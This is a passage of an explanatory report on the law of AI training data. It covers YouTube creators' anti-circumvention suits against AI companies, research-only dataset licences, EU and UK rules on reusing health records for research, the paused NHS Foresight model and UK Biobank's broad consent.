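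Section 1201 forbids breaking access controls. If a measure only prevents copying, the law forbids supplying tools to break it, but not breaking it. The main question is therefore whether YouTube controls access to videos that anyone can watch for free.

The creators first described YouTube's protections in general terms. After ByteDance asked the court to dismiss the case, they listed five measures, and they made the same change in the Meta case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. YouTube scrambles the address of each video file, which its player must unscramble, and the address expires after a while. The player must also send a token proving that a request comes from genuine YouTube software. YouTube limits or blocks visitors who request too much, and gives suspected bots a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines.

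The companies answer that these measures stop people from downloading files but not from watching them. ByteDance's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares YouTube to a cinema, where a locked projection booth keeps the audience away from the reel but still lets them see the film. It argues that an appeal court's 2017 ruling against VidAngel, a company that decrypted DVDs, doesn't apply because nobody can watch an encrypted film until it is decrypted, whereas YouTube hides only the file's address.

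This distinction is reasonable, but the creators argue in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that a browser can't stream a video unless it unscrambles the address or supplies the token. The ordinary viewer doesn't notice because the player does it automatically. If so, YouTube's measures resemble DVD encryption, since a DVD player also decrypts the disc without asking the viewer to do anything. The creators count eight decisions that rejected the companies' argument about YouTube, some in suits that record labels and musicians brought against AI music generators.

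ByteDance's other objections don't rely on the research status of the datasets. It argues that YouTube is the injured party because the measures belong to YouTube. It also denies that downloading cost the creators any advertising income, because a machine processing a video doesn't replace a human viewer, and the creators don't allege that ByteDance would otherwise have played more than 100 million clips through YouTube's player. Finally, it says the creators haven't identified which tool it used on which video.

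The creators have won the rulings so far:

- **Snap.** On 19 August 2026 Judge André Birotte held that Snap must face the claims, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports. The creators' brief against Apple quotes his reasoning that the measures control access by "ensuring access only through the permitted channel". He has also joined the case with a similar one by another YouTube creator, Nicole Chmura.
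- **ByteDance.** Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the suit on 2 October. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, she found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of the protections.
- **Apple.** Apple argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law. Judge Richard Seeborg let the case proceed on 9 October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).
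- **Amazon.** In June the company asked a Seattle court to dismiss the suit over its video generator, Nova Reel. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports its argument that the creators had failed to link it to the datasets, which made their allegations "entirely speculative".

In November a New York judge also refused to dismiss a similar YouTube suit against Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. At this stage judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and they have not found that any company circumvented anything or used a research dataset in a product.

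If the creators' reading of section 1201 prevails, a university that used yt-dlp to collect YouTube videos for a purely academic study could face the same claim as Snap. A rule that the Librarian of Congress adopted in 2021 lets university researchers break the digital locks on lawfully acquired films and e-books in order to mine them, but it covers only discs and downloads, not streaming sites.

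### What does "research only" bind?

A research condition on a dataset of links might apply to the list, the pictures or videos it points to, or a model trained on them. The list's maker directly controls only the list.

A dataset's maker can set terms for the list itself, to the extent that it owns rights in the list or the user agrees to a contract. Only the maker can enforce those terms, so a research condition does little to protect a photographer if the maker does not enforce it.

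The maker of a list usually has no rights in the pictures or videos on it, so it can't give permission to copy them. Marking the list "non-commercial" gives the owners no protection beyond what they already have under copyright law. Following the list's terms doesn't by itself make copying the pictures lawful, and a developer who breaks them may still have a lawful basis for copying, such as Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

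Whether a dataset's conditions cover models trained on it depends on their wording. Microsoft's terms for HD-VILA-100M ban commercial use of "any Results", which most naturally includes a model, since people use such data to train models. But a contract binds those who accept it. If a research group trained a model on the dataset and published the weights without passing on the ban, a company that downloaded them might never have agreed to any terms.

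In April 2023 an academic team released CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, as part of DataComp, a project that tests ways of selecting training data. Hong and colleagues report that the team meant it for academic research and didn't condone its use to train deployed models. The team nevertheless released the list under the same Creative Commons licence as LAION-5B, which permits commercial use, so a company could act against the team's wishes without breaching the licence. The licence covers only the table of links and captions.

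Hugging Face, which hosts the DataComp datasets, had counted 2.2 million downloads when Hong and colleagues wrote their paper, including half a million in October 2024. The count includes smaller subsets as well as CommonPool, and one user may download many times. Hong and colleagues found people on the project's support pages who mentioned downloading the data for a company, but couldn't tell whether those companies were doing research or building products. They found no confirmed case of a commercially deployed model trained on CommonPool.

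Keeping the list separate from the pictures also affects who answers complaints. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of the LAION team replied that the site hosting the images was responsible, because LAION hosted none of them. Lists of links can also miss opt-outs that sites add later. CommonPool's links come from web snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022, before many sites posted instructions against AI crawling. Hong and colleagues write that the downloading software didn't check a site's current instructions, although it did respect refusals attached to individual images.

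### How often do the terms get lost?

Three groups of researchers have measured what happens to restrictions as people copy, combine and republish datasets.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collaboration of AI researchers and lawyers, manually traced datasets back to their original makers. It found that 23% of supervised datasets, which pair examples with the answers a model should learn to give, carry research-only or non-commercial terms. Its 2023 audit of more than 1,800 text datasets also found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence in more than 70% of cases and gave the wrong one in more than half. A developer who relied on a hosting site's label would often have missed the restriction.

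*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (2025), a paper from LG AI Research, part of the Korean electronics group, examined 2,852 datasets whose own terms appeared to allow commercial use. An AI agent traced each dataset's sources, and the sources of those sources, and collected the terms at every step. Only 605 datasets, or 21%, still appeared to allow commercial use once those terms were included. A dataset could be ruled out if, for example, its publisher released questions and answers under a permissive licence but took the passages from a collection that allows only research.

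LG's figure is much more alarming than the Data Provenance one, partly because it measures something different. Data Provenance's 23% counts restrictions that the datasets' makers imposed. LG looked only at datasets without an evident restriction and checked whether their source data had any. LG's figure also depends on its judgement of which upstream terms still apply. A court might find that some of them don't bind a later user, or that a few restricted passages don't restrict a whole dataset. The safer conclusion is that a dataset's licence is poor evidence of what the terms on its source data allow.

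In 2021 Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three problematic datasets of faces and people. Microsoft had withdrawn one of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, in 2019, and Duke University had withdrawn another, made from campus surveillance footage. Researchers went on using both through copies and derivative datasets that other people had made. They also found that some developers had trained models on non-commercial datasets and released the models under licences allowing commercial use.

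The study covered academic papers, so it can't show how many companies used the withdrawn data. It does show that withdrawing a dataset fails to stop even researchers from using it, although they publish what they use and can be shamed for it. Companies have less reason to disclose what data they use.

LAION took its LAION-5B dataset offline in December 2023 after David Thiel of Stanford found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. In August 2024 it released a version without the links to such material that he and others had detected. The replacement protected new users but couldn't remove anything from copies that companies already held, or from models they had already trained, such as Stable Diffusion.

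### Would companies have done it anyway?

Several companies collected their own training data. OpenAI had collected its 400 million image-text pairs for CLIP before LAION existed. In August 2024 the news site 404 Media published leaked Nvidia messages in which staff discussed using yt-dlp and rotating virtual machines to collect what one executive called a human lifetime of video every day. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) notes that the creators suing Nvidia rely on those messages. The messages also suggest that Nvidia's staff used a research dataset, HD-VG-130M, despite its academic-use terms, even though the company could scrape for itself.

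How useful a research dataset was to a company depends on what the dataset provided. It may have provided legal cover, lower costs or engineering work already done, and the evidence for each is different.

Research status gave the companies little legal cover, since they have to defend their own downloads. In the YouTube cases, a non-commercial licence makes the companies' position slightly worse, because the creators cite it as proof of knowledge. A company would look more innocent if it scraped the videos itself than if it downloaded a list that forbids commercial use. Baio's charge is stronger where a company takes only finished weights, but that doesn't describe Stable Diffusion very well, because its developers trained it on computing that Stability AI supplied.

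Using a research dataset saved a large company only a little money on collection. If Schuhmann's figure is roughly right, a company that could spend $600,000 on training could also have paid for LAION's filtering. Captioning costs more, and Panda-70M supplied captions for about 70 million clips. The greatest potential saving was the licence fee, but a company that scraped the data itself would also avoid that fee, so the saving can't be attributed to research status.

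Research datasets probably helped commercial developers most with engineering. The CommonPool team extracted addresses from years of web snapshots, removed duplicates and unsafe material, and wrote software to download the rest. They and others then published results showing which selections trained better models. A developer using such a dataset starts with a method known to work and can compare its model with those of other developers.

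That help mattered more to some companies than others. Google, OpenAI and Meta had the staff to build such collections, so a research list probably saved them weeks or months. Stability AI was a young company without a comparable data team, and it probably could not have released an image generator in August 2022 without both LAION and the Munich group. Nobody has measured how much longer companies would have taken without this help, so any estimate is a guess. One clue is that video generators improved rapidly after Oxford withdrew WebVid in February 2024, as did image generators while LAION-5B was offline. By then the leading developers either had their own data or had kept copies.

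Published lists also helped the creators, as LAION's had helped Kneschke. They could name the 285 videos in HD-VILA-100M that came from H3 Podcast Highlights, Ted Entertainment's second channel. Plaintiffs without such a list struggle. In August 2026 Judge Corley dismissed a suit against Adobe because the authors hadn't alleged enough facts to show that Adobe had trained on their works, and ByteDance cited that ruling in its own defence. Six weeks later she let the creators' case against ByteDance go ahead.

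## When may personal and health data be reused for research, and does a company's AI work count?

Patients rarely own the copyright in their medical records, so the copyright exceptions that helped LAION have little to do with reusing the records. Data-protection law, medical confidentiality and research ethics govern reuse instead. All three have easier terms for research, and companies can claim some of those terms.

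### How EU law treats research on patient records

Suppose the hospital in the lung-scan example wants its researchers to reuse the scans. The GDPR's presumption that research is a compatible use solves only one of the hospital's legal problems, purpose limitation. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the presumption also applies when the hospital supplies the scans to another organisation, including a company, for that organisation's own research.

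The hospital also needs a lawful basis for the research, which the EDPB treats as a separate matter. A public hospital that handles records as part of a public task can often rely on that task again. This is harder for an organisation that collected the data with people's consent or under a legal obligation, since the research may go beyond what those people agreed to or what the law required. A company will often rely on legitimate interest, which means weighing its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB would give genuine research significant weight here, even if the company hopes to profit.

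Health data needs a further justification, because the GDPR prohibits its use by default. Article 9 lifts the ban for scientific research if an EU or national law permits the research and provides specific safeguards. Where no such law exists, researchers can ask for explicit consent. Member states may add conditions for health and genetic data, so a study that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

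Article 89 then requires safeguards. The EDPB expects researchers to use anonymous data if the study can be done with it, and otherwise pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. They may use directly identifying data only if strictly necessary. Researchers who apply these safeguards can keep data for longer, and can refuse a patient's request for erasure if deletion would seriously impair the study. To keep records, they must at least specify an area of research and explain how they expect to use the data.

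### Which company projects count

Scientific research under the GDPR can be privately funded (Recital 159), so the source of funding doesn't decide whether work qualifies. The EDPB gives an example that doesn't qualify, in which a retailer analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. Marketing staff do the analysis, the results aren't shared outside the company, and the work adds nothing to scientific knowledge.

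Most commercial AI development is less clear-cut. A company that trains a model for sale will have some difficulty with two of the EDPB's six factors. Its researchers must be free to choose their questions and methods and to publish what they find, and outsiders must be able to scrutinise the work, although the company may protect legitimate trade secrets. A laboratory that publishes its methods and tests for a cancer detector could satisfy both factors. A developer whose product team wants better medical answers from a chatbot, and which adds hospital notes to the training data but publishes little about it, probably couldn't.

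The EDPB presumes that work meeting all six factors is research. An organisation that misses some of them can still claim to be doing research, but must justify that claim. This leaves regulators a good deal of discretion.

### When the purpose turns to a product

If a company wants to use the scans for a product, in work that no longer counts as research, the compatibility test in Article 6(4) applies. Compatibility depends on the link between the old and new purposes, the circumstances in which the data was collected, how sensitive it is, the consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. The sensitivity of health data weighs against compatibility, and a patient who had a scan for a persistent cough is unlikely to expect a company to use it to improve its software. If the new use is incompatible, the company would need the patients' consent or a law authorising the use, or it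 would have to anonymise the scans so that the GDPR no longer applied to them.

It is often hard to tell when the purpose has changed, because technological development can be research. Building a prototype and testing it in a clinical trial may both count as research, even if the company intends to sell the result. In one of the EDPB's examples, a private institute that studied a dialect on social media reuses the posts to develop a spelling app. The reuse still counts as research because the institute will use the app to study how people's writing improves. If the institute had only wanted to sell the app, it would probably have had to apply the compatibility test.

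Soh points out that telling people their data will be used to train a model may not cover maintaining or updating the model once it is in use. A company that retrains its software every year on new patient records needs a stated purpose that includes retraining.

### The definition of research is changing

Legislators and regulators have produced three new definitions since 2025, and a company could meet some of them more easily than others.

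| Text | Status | What counts as scientific research | Must outsiders be able to check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, recital 159 | Guides interpretation of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 | A broad range, including privately funded research | Not mentioned |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Main data-protection provisions in force since February 2026 | Research that can reasonably be described as scientific | No |
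| Digital Omnibus | European Commission proposal of November 2025 | Research that adds to knowledge or applies it in new ways, aims to benefit society and follows ethical standards | No |
| EDPB guidelines | Draft of April 2026 | Research that meets six factors, or that the organisation can otherwise justify | Yes, as one of the factors |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states before it takes effect. Its definition of scientific research resembles three of the EDPB's factors and expressly allows commercial aims, but omits independence and verifiability. A company that kept its results secret could therefore qualify more easily than under the EDPB's draft.

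The Omnibus would also give AI developers less reason to claim that they are doing research. It would confirm that developing an AI system can be a legitimate interest, and would allow some sensitive data to remain in a training set after the developer had tried to remove it. This would help a company that accidentally collects some people's diagnoses while scraping the web, but would be little use to one that wants hospital records, because that company is collecting the records for the diagnoses.

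The British act requires a public interest only for public-health studies, though it does keep safeguards. Researchers must use data that doesn't identify people if that is enough for the study, and they generally can't use the research to make decisions about particular individuals, except in approved medical research. In *UK Biobank and the great British data gamble*, the barrister Raj Joshi objects that the act widens access to data before systems of containment and audit are strong enough. He is criticising the act as a whole, but his objection applies with some force to its definition of research, which leaves so much to the organisation claiming that its work qualifies.

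### The European Health Data Space

The EU has adopted a separate system for health records, the European Health Data Space. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use will apply from 26 March 2029. Genetic data and a few other categories will follow in March 2031.

Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available to applicants who obtain a permit from a national health data access body. A company can apply on the same terms as a university, because the decision depends on the purpose. Permitted purposes include health research, the development of health products, and the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms, including AI systems. EU legislators have therefore already decided much of what the GDPR leaves to the compatibility test. A company could get a permit to train a cancer detector on the records and sell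 it, but would find it much harder to get one to make a general chatbot more fluent, because the work has to serve health or care.

The regulation prohibits using the data to refuse someone insurance or raise their premiums, make decisions about job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. An insurer could apply to use the data to study heart disease, but not to set premiums for people who have it.

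Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may take away only anonymous results, which they must publish within 18 months of finishing. People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, though this won't withdraw their data from projects that already have a permit. Member states may let public bodies override the opt-out for certain important public-interest purposes.

In British focus groups described in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, participants' trust depended on benefit to patients, suitable custodians and strict access controls. They disliked commercially driven sharing that didn't benefit patients. The Health Data Space largely meets the wish for controls. It does less to ensure that patients benefit, since a company must pursue a health purpose but needn't share its profits or supply the product cheaply to the hospitals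 whose records it used.

### The American route

An American company may not need a research exemption. The Common Rule doesn't cover properly de-identified records, and neither does HIPAA, which binds health providers, insurers and their contractors.

Under HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify records in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and most dates more precise than a year, provided it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what remains. Or an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. The hospital may then sell the records to an AI company for any purpose, without asking the patients or an ethics board. Contracts and state laws can add limits. California, for example, requires contracts for the sale of such data to prohibit re-identification.

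Whether a project counts as research matters somewhat more if the developer needs exact dates, as it might for a model that predicts the course of an illness. HIPAA lets hospitals share a "limited data set", which can include dates and postcodes but not names, for research, public health or health-care operations, under an agreement that restricts its use. Otherwise the developer has to persuade an expert that the dates are very unlikely to identify patients.

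European law was less permissive until recently, because regulators treated coded records as personal data even when the recipient had no key. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such data might not be personal for a recipient that can't realistically identify anyone. This could give companies in Europe something closer to the American route, depending on how much detail the records contain. The European Data Protection Board is preparing guidelines on anonymisation and set up a team in April to finish them faster (EDPB, 2026).

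### Foresight

The clearest large-scale test of these rules is Foresight, a British project that no company owns. Researchers at University College London and King's College London announced it in May 2025. It is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the researchers based it on Meta's Llama 2. The training data consisted of eight datasets covering 57 million people and about 8 billion events, according to *UK AI 2025*, slides by project member Ellershaw (2025).

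The trouble arose over one dataset of general practitioner (GP) records. Each English practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Doctors also owe patients a duty of confidentiality, which normally requires consent for uses beyond their care. In 2020 the health secretary issued notices requiring organisations to process confidential patient information for Covid-19 purposes (*Factors associated with severe COVID-19 in immunocompromised subgroups in England*). The National Health Service (NHS) then built a national GP dataset for pandemic planning and research. According to *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on incidence of myocardial infarction, heart failure*, it contains each person's entire medical history.

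British data-protection law has the same presumption in favour of research as the GDPR, so purpose limitation alone was unlikely to stop Foresight. But the presumption doesn't widen a power that covers only Covid-19, or a contract based on that power, so the project had to be research on Covid specifically.

#### Who approved it

NHS England had inherited an agreement to share the data with a consortium of universities studying heart disease and Covid. The charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) led the consortium through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. In *Medical Records*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Merron (2025) listed eight dates between 2020 and 2022 on which independent advisers reviewed the agreement. A professional advisory group of GPs also considered it in June 2020 and July 2021.

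The consortium's own oversight committee, which included an NHS representative, reviewed individual projects rather than these advisers. Foresight began in 2023, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the privacy regulator by medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. If that date is right, the GP advisers had last looked at the agreement about two years before anyone started training the model.

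#### The doctors' objection and the pause

In a letter to NHS England quoted by Patient Safety Learning, the joint computing committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of the project, and questioned whether it was lawful. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

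NHS England paused Foresight on 29 May 2025 so that its data protection officer could review it. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England replied that the GP advisers had reviewed the agreement, that approved researchers worked inside its own secure system, and that NHS staff checked results before they left it. A system where researchers analyse data without taking it away is called a trusted research environment, and the check on results is called an output check. The reply addresses concerns about leaks well, but the doctors had asked whether the project was within the permitted purpose.

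#### Was it Covid research?

The project's official title was "a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic". medConfidential dismisses the Covid label as a fig leaf and says the project's publicity barely mentioned it until the row began. That is slightly overstated, since Digital Health's launch report, *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, noted that the pilot was restricted to Covid research. Ellershaw's slides include the same restriction.

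The publicity supports part of the criticism. King's College London promised predictions of heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses, and a shift towards preventive care. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* suggested that the model could transform patient care. Researchers could study all of these as indirect effects of the pandemic, but then almost any illness would qualify. A model trained on everyone's medical history to predict Covid outcomes can also predict much else, so the restriction has to cover how people use the model as well as how they trained it.

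#### What happened next

medConfidential's complaint, which cites the minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, reports that NHS England scrapped the consortium's approval route in June 2025 and sent pending projects to the group. The group declined to support most of them, even though the consortium had already approved them. When it later advised on eight projects, it cautioned that any published results must flow from Covid purposes. These were other projects, so they don't show that Foresight would have failed, but they do suggest that the consortium had interpreted "Covid" more loosely than the NHS's advisers did.

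Few public documents cover what happened next. NHS England's *AGD minutes* (2025) for August note only a verbal update on Foresight in a confidential session. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England from a requester. The only account of the ICO's findings comes from a critic, medConfidential, in *The Adolescent Health Study*. According to medConfidential, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project and that NHS England, not HDR UK, was legally responsible for the data, but found that the project hadn't followed NHS England's rules. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still describes the project as paused.

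#### What the researchers claim, and the criticism

The researchers published a paper about the national model in August 2026. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to measure how well it predicted direct and indirect Covid outcomes. Before the pause, they hadn't asked NHS England to check and release those measurements. They now say the model's potential benefits depend on transparent governance and testing in real clinics. A 2024 study led by King's found that an earlier version forecast diagnoses accurately, which is evidence for the method but not for the national model.

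medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that the team must either produce checked results, admit that the 2025 publicity had no basis, or admit to ignoring the rules. There is a more charitable explanation, which is that the publicity described hopes. Most of it said what the model "could" do. But NHS England's case study claimed that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential", and nobody outside the secure system had any results that demonstrated it.

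medConfidential also disputes who made the decisions. It says HDR UK told the regulator that it had made none about access to the data. Yet the 2026 paper directs people who want access to HDR UK's data science centre, and credits the centre's then leader with coordinating approvals. An address for enquiries proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is Merron's answer, which confirms that the agreement let the consortium's members approve projects, subject to their committee. It is hard to reconcile this with the idea that NHS England decided everything.

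Another dispute is over whether the records were anonymous. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said they were, and the project's publicity said that personal information had been "stripped away". medConfidential says that coded records are still personal data, and that the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children would probably be enough to single her out and reveal everything else linked to her. The Oxford privacy researcher Luc Rocher, quoted by ZME Science, also says such rich data is "incredibly hard to anonymize". The training data left out people who had refused to share their GP records, but that refusal didn't cover their hospital records.

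The two sides agree that the model should stay under NHS control. According to Ellershaw, the model and its predictions remain in the secure system, and Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supply the computing, can't see the data or the model, or influence the research questions. medConfidential would go further and let only findings out, such as which patients respond to a drug, because the model may contain patient data.

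Nobody has yet decided the terms on which a company could use Foresight. When the project was announced, Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology told the Science Media Centre that the terms should be settled early. Any deal would have to satisfy the Covid restriction or replace it. In February 2026 the government agreed to let UK Biobank's researchers, who include companies, use coded GP records, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). That approval covers volunteers who consented to research, whereas most of the 57 million people whose records trained Foresight were not volunteers.

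## Does broad consent to research cover training a commercial AI model?

UK Biobank's volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010 by signing a form that mentions neither AI nor any particular study. Their broad consent very probably covers a company that trains a model to predict heart disease, but probably not one that wants the records to make a general chatbot more fluent. For the many projects in between, it depends on what volunteers understood "health research" to mean and on who checks the applications.

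### Why biobanks use broad consent

An ordinary consent form describes one study. A biobank's form can't do this, because the biobank stores samples and records for studies that researchers may propose decades later. According to UK Biobank's *Further Information Leaflet* (2009), "it is impossible to predict all of the uses" of the samples. Asking for consent again before each project would mean contacting 500,000 people thousands of times.

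Under broad consent, governance is supposed to make up for the missing detail about future studies. Volunteers decide whether to trust an institution to judge studies for them, subject to published rules, a committee that reviews applications, and a right to withdraw. After UK Biobank adopted this model, the ethicist Heather Widdows argued that trust helps only if the "ethics and governance mechanisms are robust". Gulzaar Barn quotes her in *Consent and its discontents* (2025), a philosophical critique of UK Biobank.

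European and American rules both accept broad consent. Under Recital 33 of the GDPR, people can consent to "certain areas of scientific research" that meet recognised ethical standards, because researchers often can't fully identify their purpose when they collect data. People should be able to choose only some areas, as far as the purpose allows.

The US government's 2018 revision of the Common Rule added a broad-consent option for identifiable records and samples that an institution keeps for later research. The form must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow. It must also say what the institution may use, who may receive it and for how long, and warn people that they may not hear about individual studies. If someone refuses, an ethics board can't later waive consent for that person's material.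 American institutions have made little use of broad consent because they would have to track everyone who refused, and it is easier to de-identify the material and avoid the rule.

The American test is also useful outside the United States. Whether broad consent covers a commercial AI project depends more on whether a reasonable volunteer would have expected that use than on whether the project can be called "research".

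### What UK Biobank told volunteers about companies

Volunteers who signed UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) agreed to long-term use of their records and samples "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". They also accepted that they wouldn't benefit financially if research led to "commercial development of a new treatment".

According to UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010), approved researchers could include some "in commercial companies looking for new treatments". In the supplementary leaflet, UK Biobank wrote that "pharmaceutical and other health-based companies" would have access because this might help to identify new treatments. Its 2007 Ethics and Governance Framework stated that, before agreeing to take part, volunteers should understand that companies were likely to apply for access.

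Volunteers couldn't accept some kinds of research and refuse others. Anyone who objected to companies had to stay out.

In *Exploring how biobanks communicate the possibility of commercial access*, Samuel, Hardcastle and colleagues (2022) compared the recruitment documents of 19 publicly funded European biobanks. Fifteen mentioned commercial use or partners, but usually without explaining what the companies would do or how the public would benefit. LifeGene in Sweden doesn't admit commercial researchers, and the Amsterdam university hospital's consent form lets donors decline to contribute to commercial collaborations.

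UK Biobank's current page for participants lists commercial organisations among the approved users and no longer connects them with treatments. This is more accurate, but volunteers received the older description when they signed.

### Barn's objection

Barn accepts that UK Biobank told volunteers that companies might use their data. But she objects that its examples were all about finding treatments, so a volunteer could reasonably assume that every commercial user would be doing that. She borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's idea that people consent to an action under some description. If the description is misleading or leaves out too much, the consent doesn't extend to what actually happens.

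UK Biobank could reply that volunteers were able to ask questions. It ran a free telephone line, and staff were available to answer them at the assessment visit. O'Neill herself argued that genuine consent doesn't require overwhelming people with information, as long as they can control how much they receive. Barn answers that most people can't be expected to think of insurers or ancestry companies themselves and ask about them.

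Her argument is strongest on insurers, whose access to the data caused a public row in 2023. The leaflets promised that insurance companies "will not be given any individual's information, samples or test results". The public reasonably read this as covering participant-level data, which has one entry per person, because the sentence doesn't contain the word "identifiable". Barn thinks UK Biobank meant identifiable information and that the public misunderstood. But UK Biobank had notice of the problem, because respondents to its early consultation had specifically raised research by the insurance industry.

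Barn is less convincing about 23andMe, the genetic-testing company, which obtained access to UK Biobank data twice in 2022. She notes that consumer genetic tests are inaccurate and that the company later went bankrupt, so a buyer might acquire tools it had developed with the data. Those are good reasons to worry about the company, but the two approved projects look like health research, whoever does them. One was about filling in missing genetic data for large disease studies, and the other was about how genes and proteins relate to clinical outcomes.

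### When a harmful product comes later

In Barn's main example, too, researchers trained a model on volunteers' data and a company sells predictions. In 2015 a researcher obtained access to UK Biobank data to study the "genetic architecture" of traits such as height, body mass index and cognitive ability. The research team used machine learning on almost the whole cohort to build polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. In 2018 they reported predictors for height, bone density and educational attainment. The researcher co-founded Genomic Prediction, an American company that scores embryos for couples having IVF. It now screens only for disease risk, because it considers height and cognitive ability too controversial.

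A second company, Heliospect Genomics, obtained access in 2023. An undercover investigation found it claiming that its methods could produce a gain of "more than six IQ points" in future children.

Barn argues that embryo selection for intelligence isn't in the public interest, given the scientific doubts about the predictions and the history of eugenics. She adds that such uses arguably break the terms of consent. Some philosophers defend embryo selection, but her argument about consent has problems even for readers who share her view of it.

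A bad product isn't enough to show that UK Biobank exceeded the volunteers' consent when it approved the research. Bone density and body mass index are health traits. UK Biobank requires researchers to publish their results so that everyone can benefit, and volunteers knew this when they joined. A company could build an embryo test from published findings without ever applying for data. If every harmful use of a published result broke the volunteers' consent, no biobank could promise to respect that consent. Barn partly concedes this when she writes that objectionable uses are hard to anticipate and that stricter ethical review might not have caught them.

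The inference is much stronger if the applicant intended the objectionable product from the start. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that Heliospect had told UK Biobank it wanted to improve the prediction of complex traits, and hadn't mentioned embryo screening or IQ. UK Biobank replied that the company's use appeared consistent with its access conditions. Volunteers who give broad consent rely on a committee to judge which uses are acceptable, and the committee can't do that if applicants leave out what they plan to sell.

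Barn's argument is also stronger where the research itself is hard to describe as health-related. Someone can object that predicting educational attainment isn't health research, whether or not anyone later sells a test. If so, the breach would occur when the research was approved.

Barn treats the public interest as one of the terms on which volunteers joined, but the phrase isn't in the consent form. It appears in UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011), which came after recruitment ended, although the supplementary leaflet did promise to run the resource "for the public good". On a strict reading, a company that harms the public breaks UK Biobank's access rules but not the volunteers' consent. But in 2024, after members of a far-right group claimed to have obtained its data, UK Biobank denied any breach and told volunteers they had agreed to research in the public interest, whose findings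 "should not cause harm". If that is what they agreed to, Barn is right that consequences matter.

### How much depends on the consent

Even if Barn is right, the legal effect may be limited. UK Biobank's legal grounds for processing the data are legitimate interests and public-interest research, so defective consent wouldn't by itself make the processing unlawful under data-protection law. Barn replies that the documents, which predate the GDPR, gave volunteers the impression they were authorising the use of their data. Consent probably matters more for the linked medical records, because doctors have a duty of confidentiality.

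A lot therefore depends on the committees, and Barn doubts that they are strict enough. An advisory committee of UK Biobank's own board has replaced the independent Ethics and Governance Council that used to monitor the project. She quotes a 2019 paper in which people involved with the project called access to the data "relatively permissive" and wrote that reviewers checked only that research was viable and met the requirements.

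The requirements are also broad. According to medConfidential, the public version of the 2025 application form is one page long and asks applicants to confirm that their research is health-related, meaning that it "ultimately aims to improve human health". The possible answers are "Yes" and "Not Sure". A company that makes a cancer detector could honestly tick "Yes", and so could one that hopes its chatbot will eventually give better medical advice. Few volunteers would have expected their data to be used for the chatbot, even if it fits the definition.

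*Deepening UK Biobank Participant Engagement*, a report by the British public-participation charity Involve, records concerns about relying on the original broad consent for new kinds of technological analysis.

### Two older disputes

Scientists and donors have fought over the limits of consent before, and the wording of the form didn't settle either of these cases.

In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. The donors understood that the research was about diabetes, but the form they signed referred more broadly to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's own account of its origins. A member of the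 tribe learned of these other studies in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

The tribe sued, and in 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the samples. No court decided whether the form had covered the research, though the geneticist who led the work maintained that it had. The case supports Barn's view that a broad sentence on a form doesn't cancel a narrower explanation given alongside it. The disputed work was academic, so the case isn't a precedent about companies.

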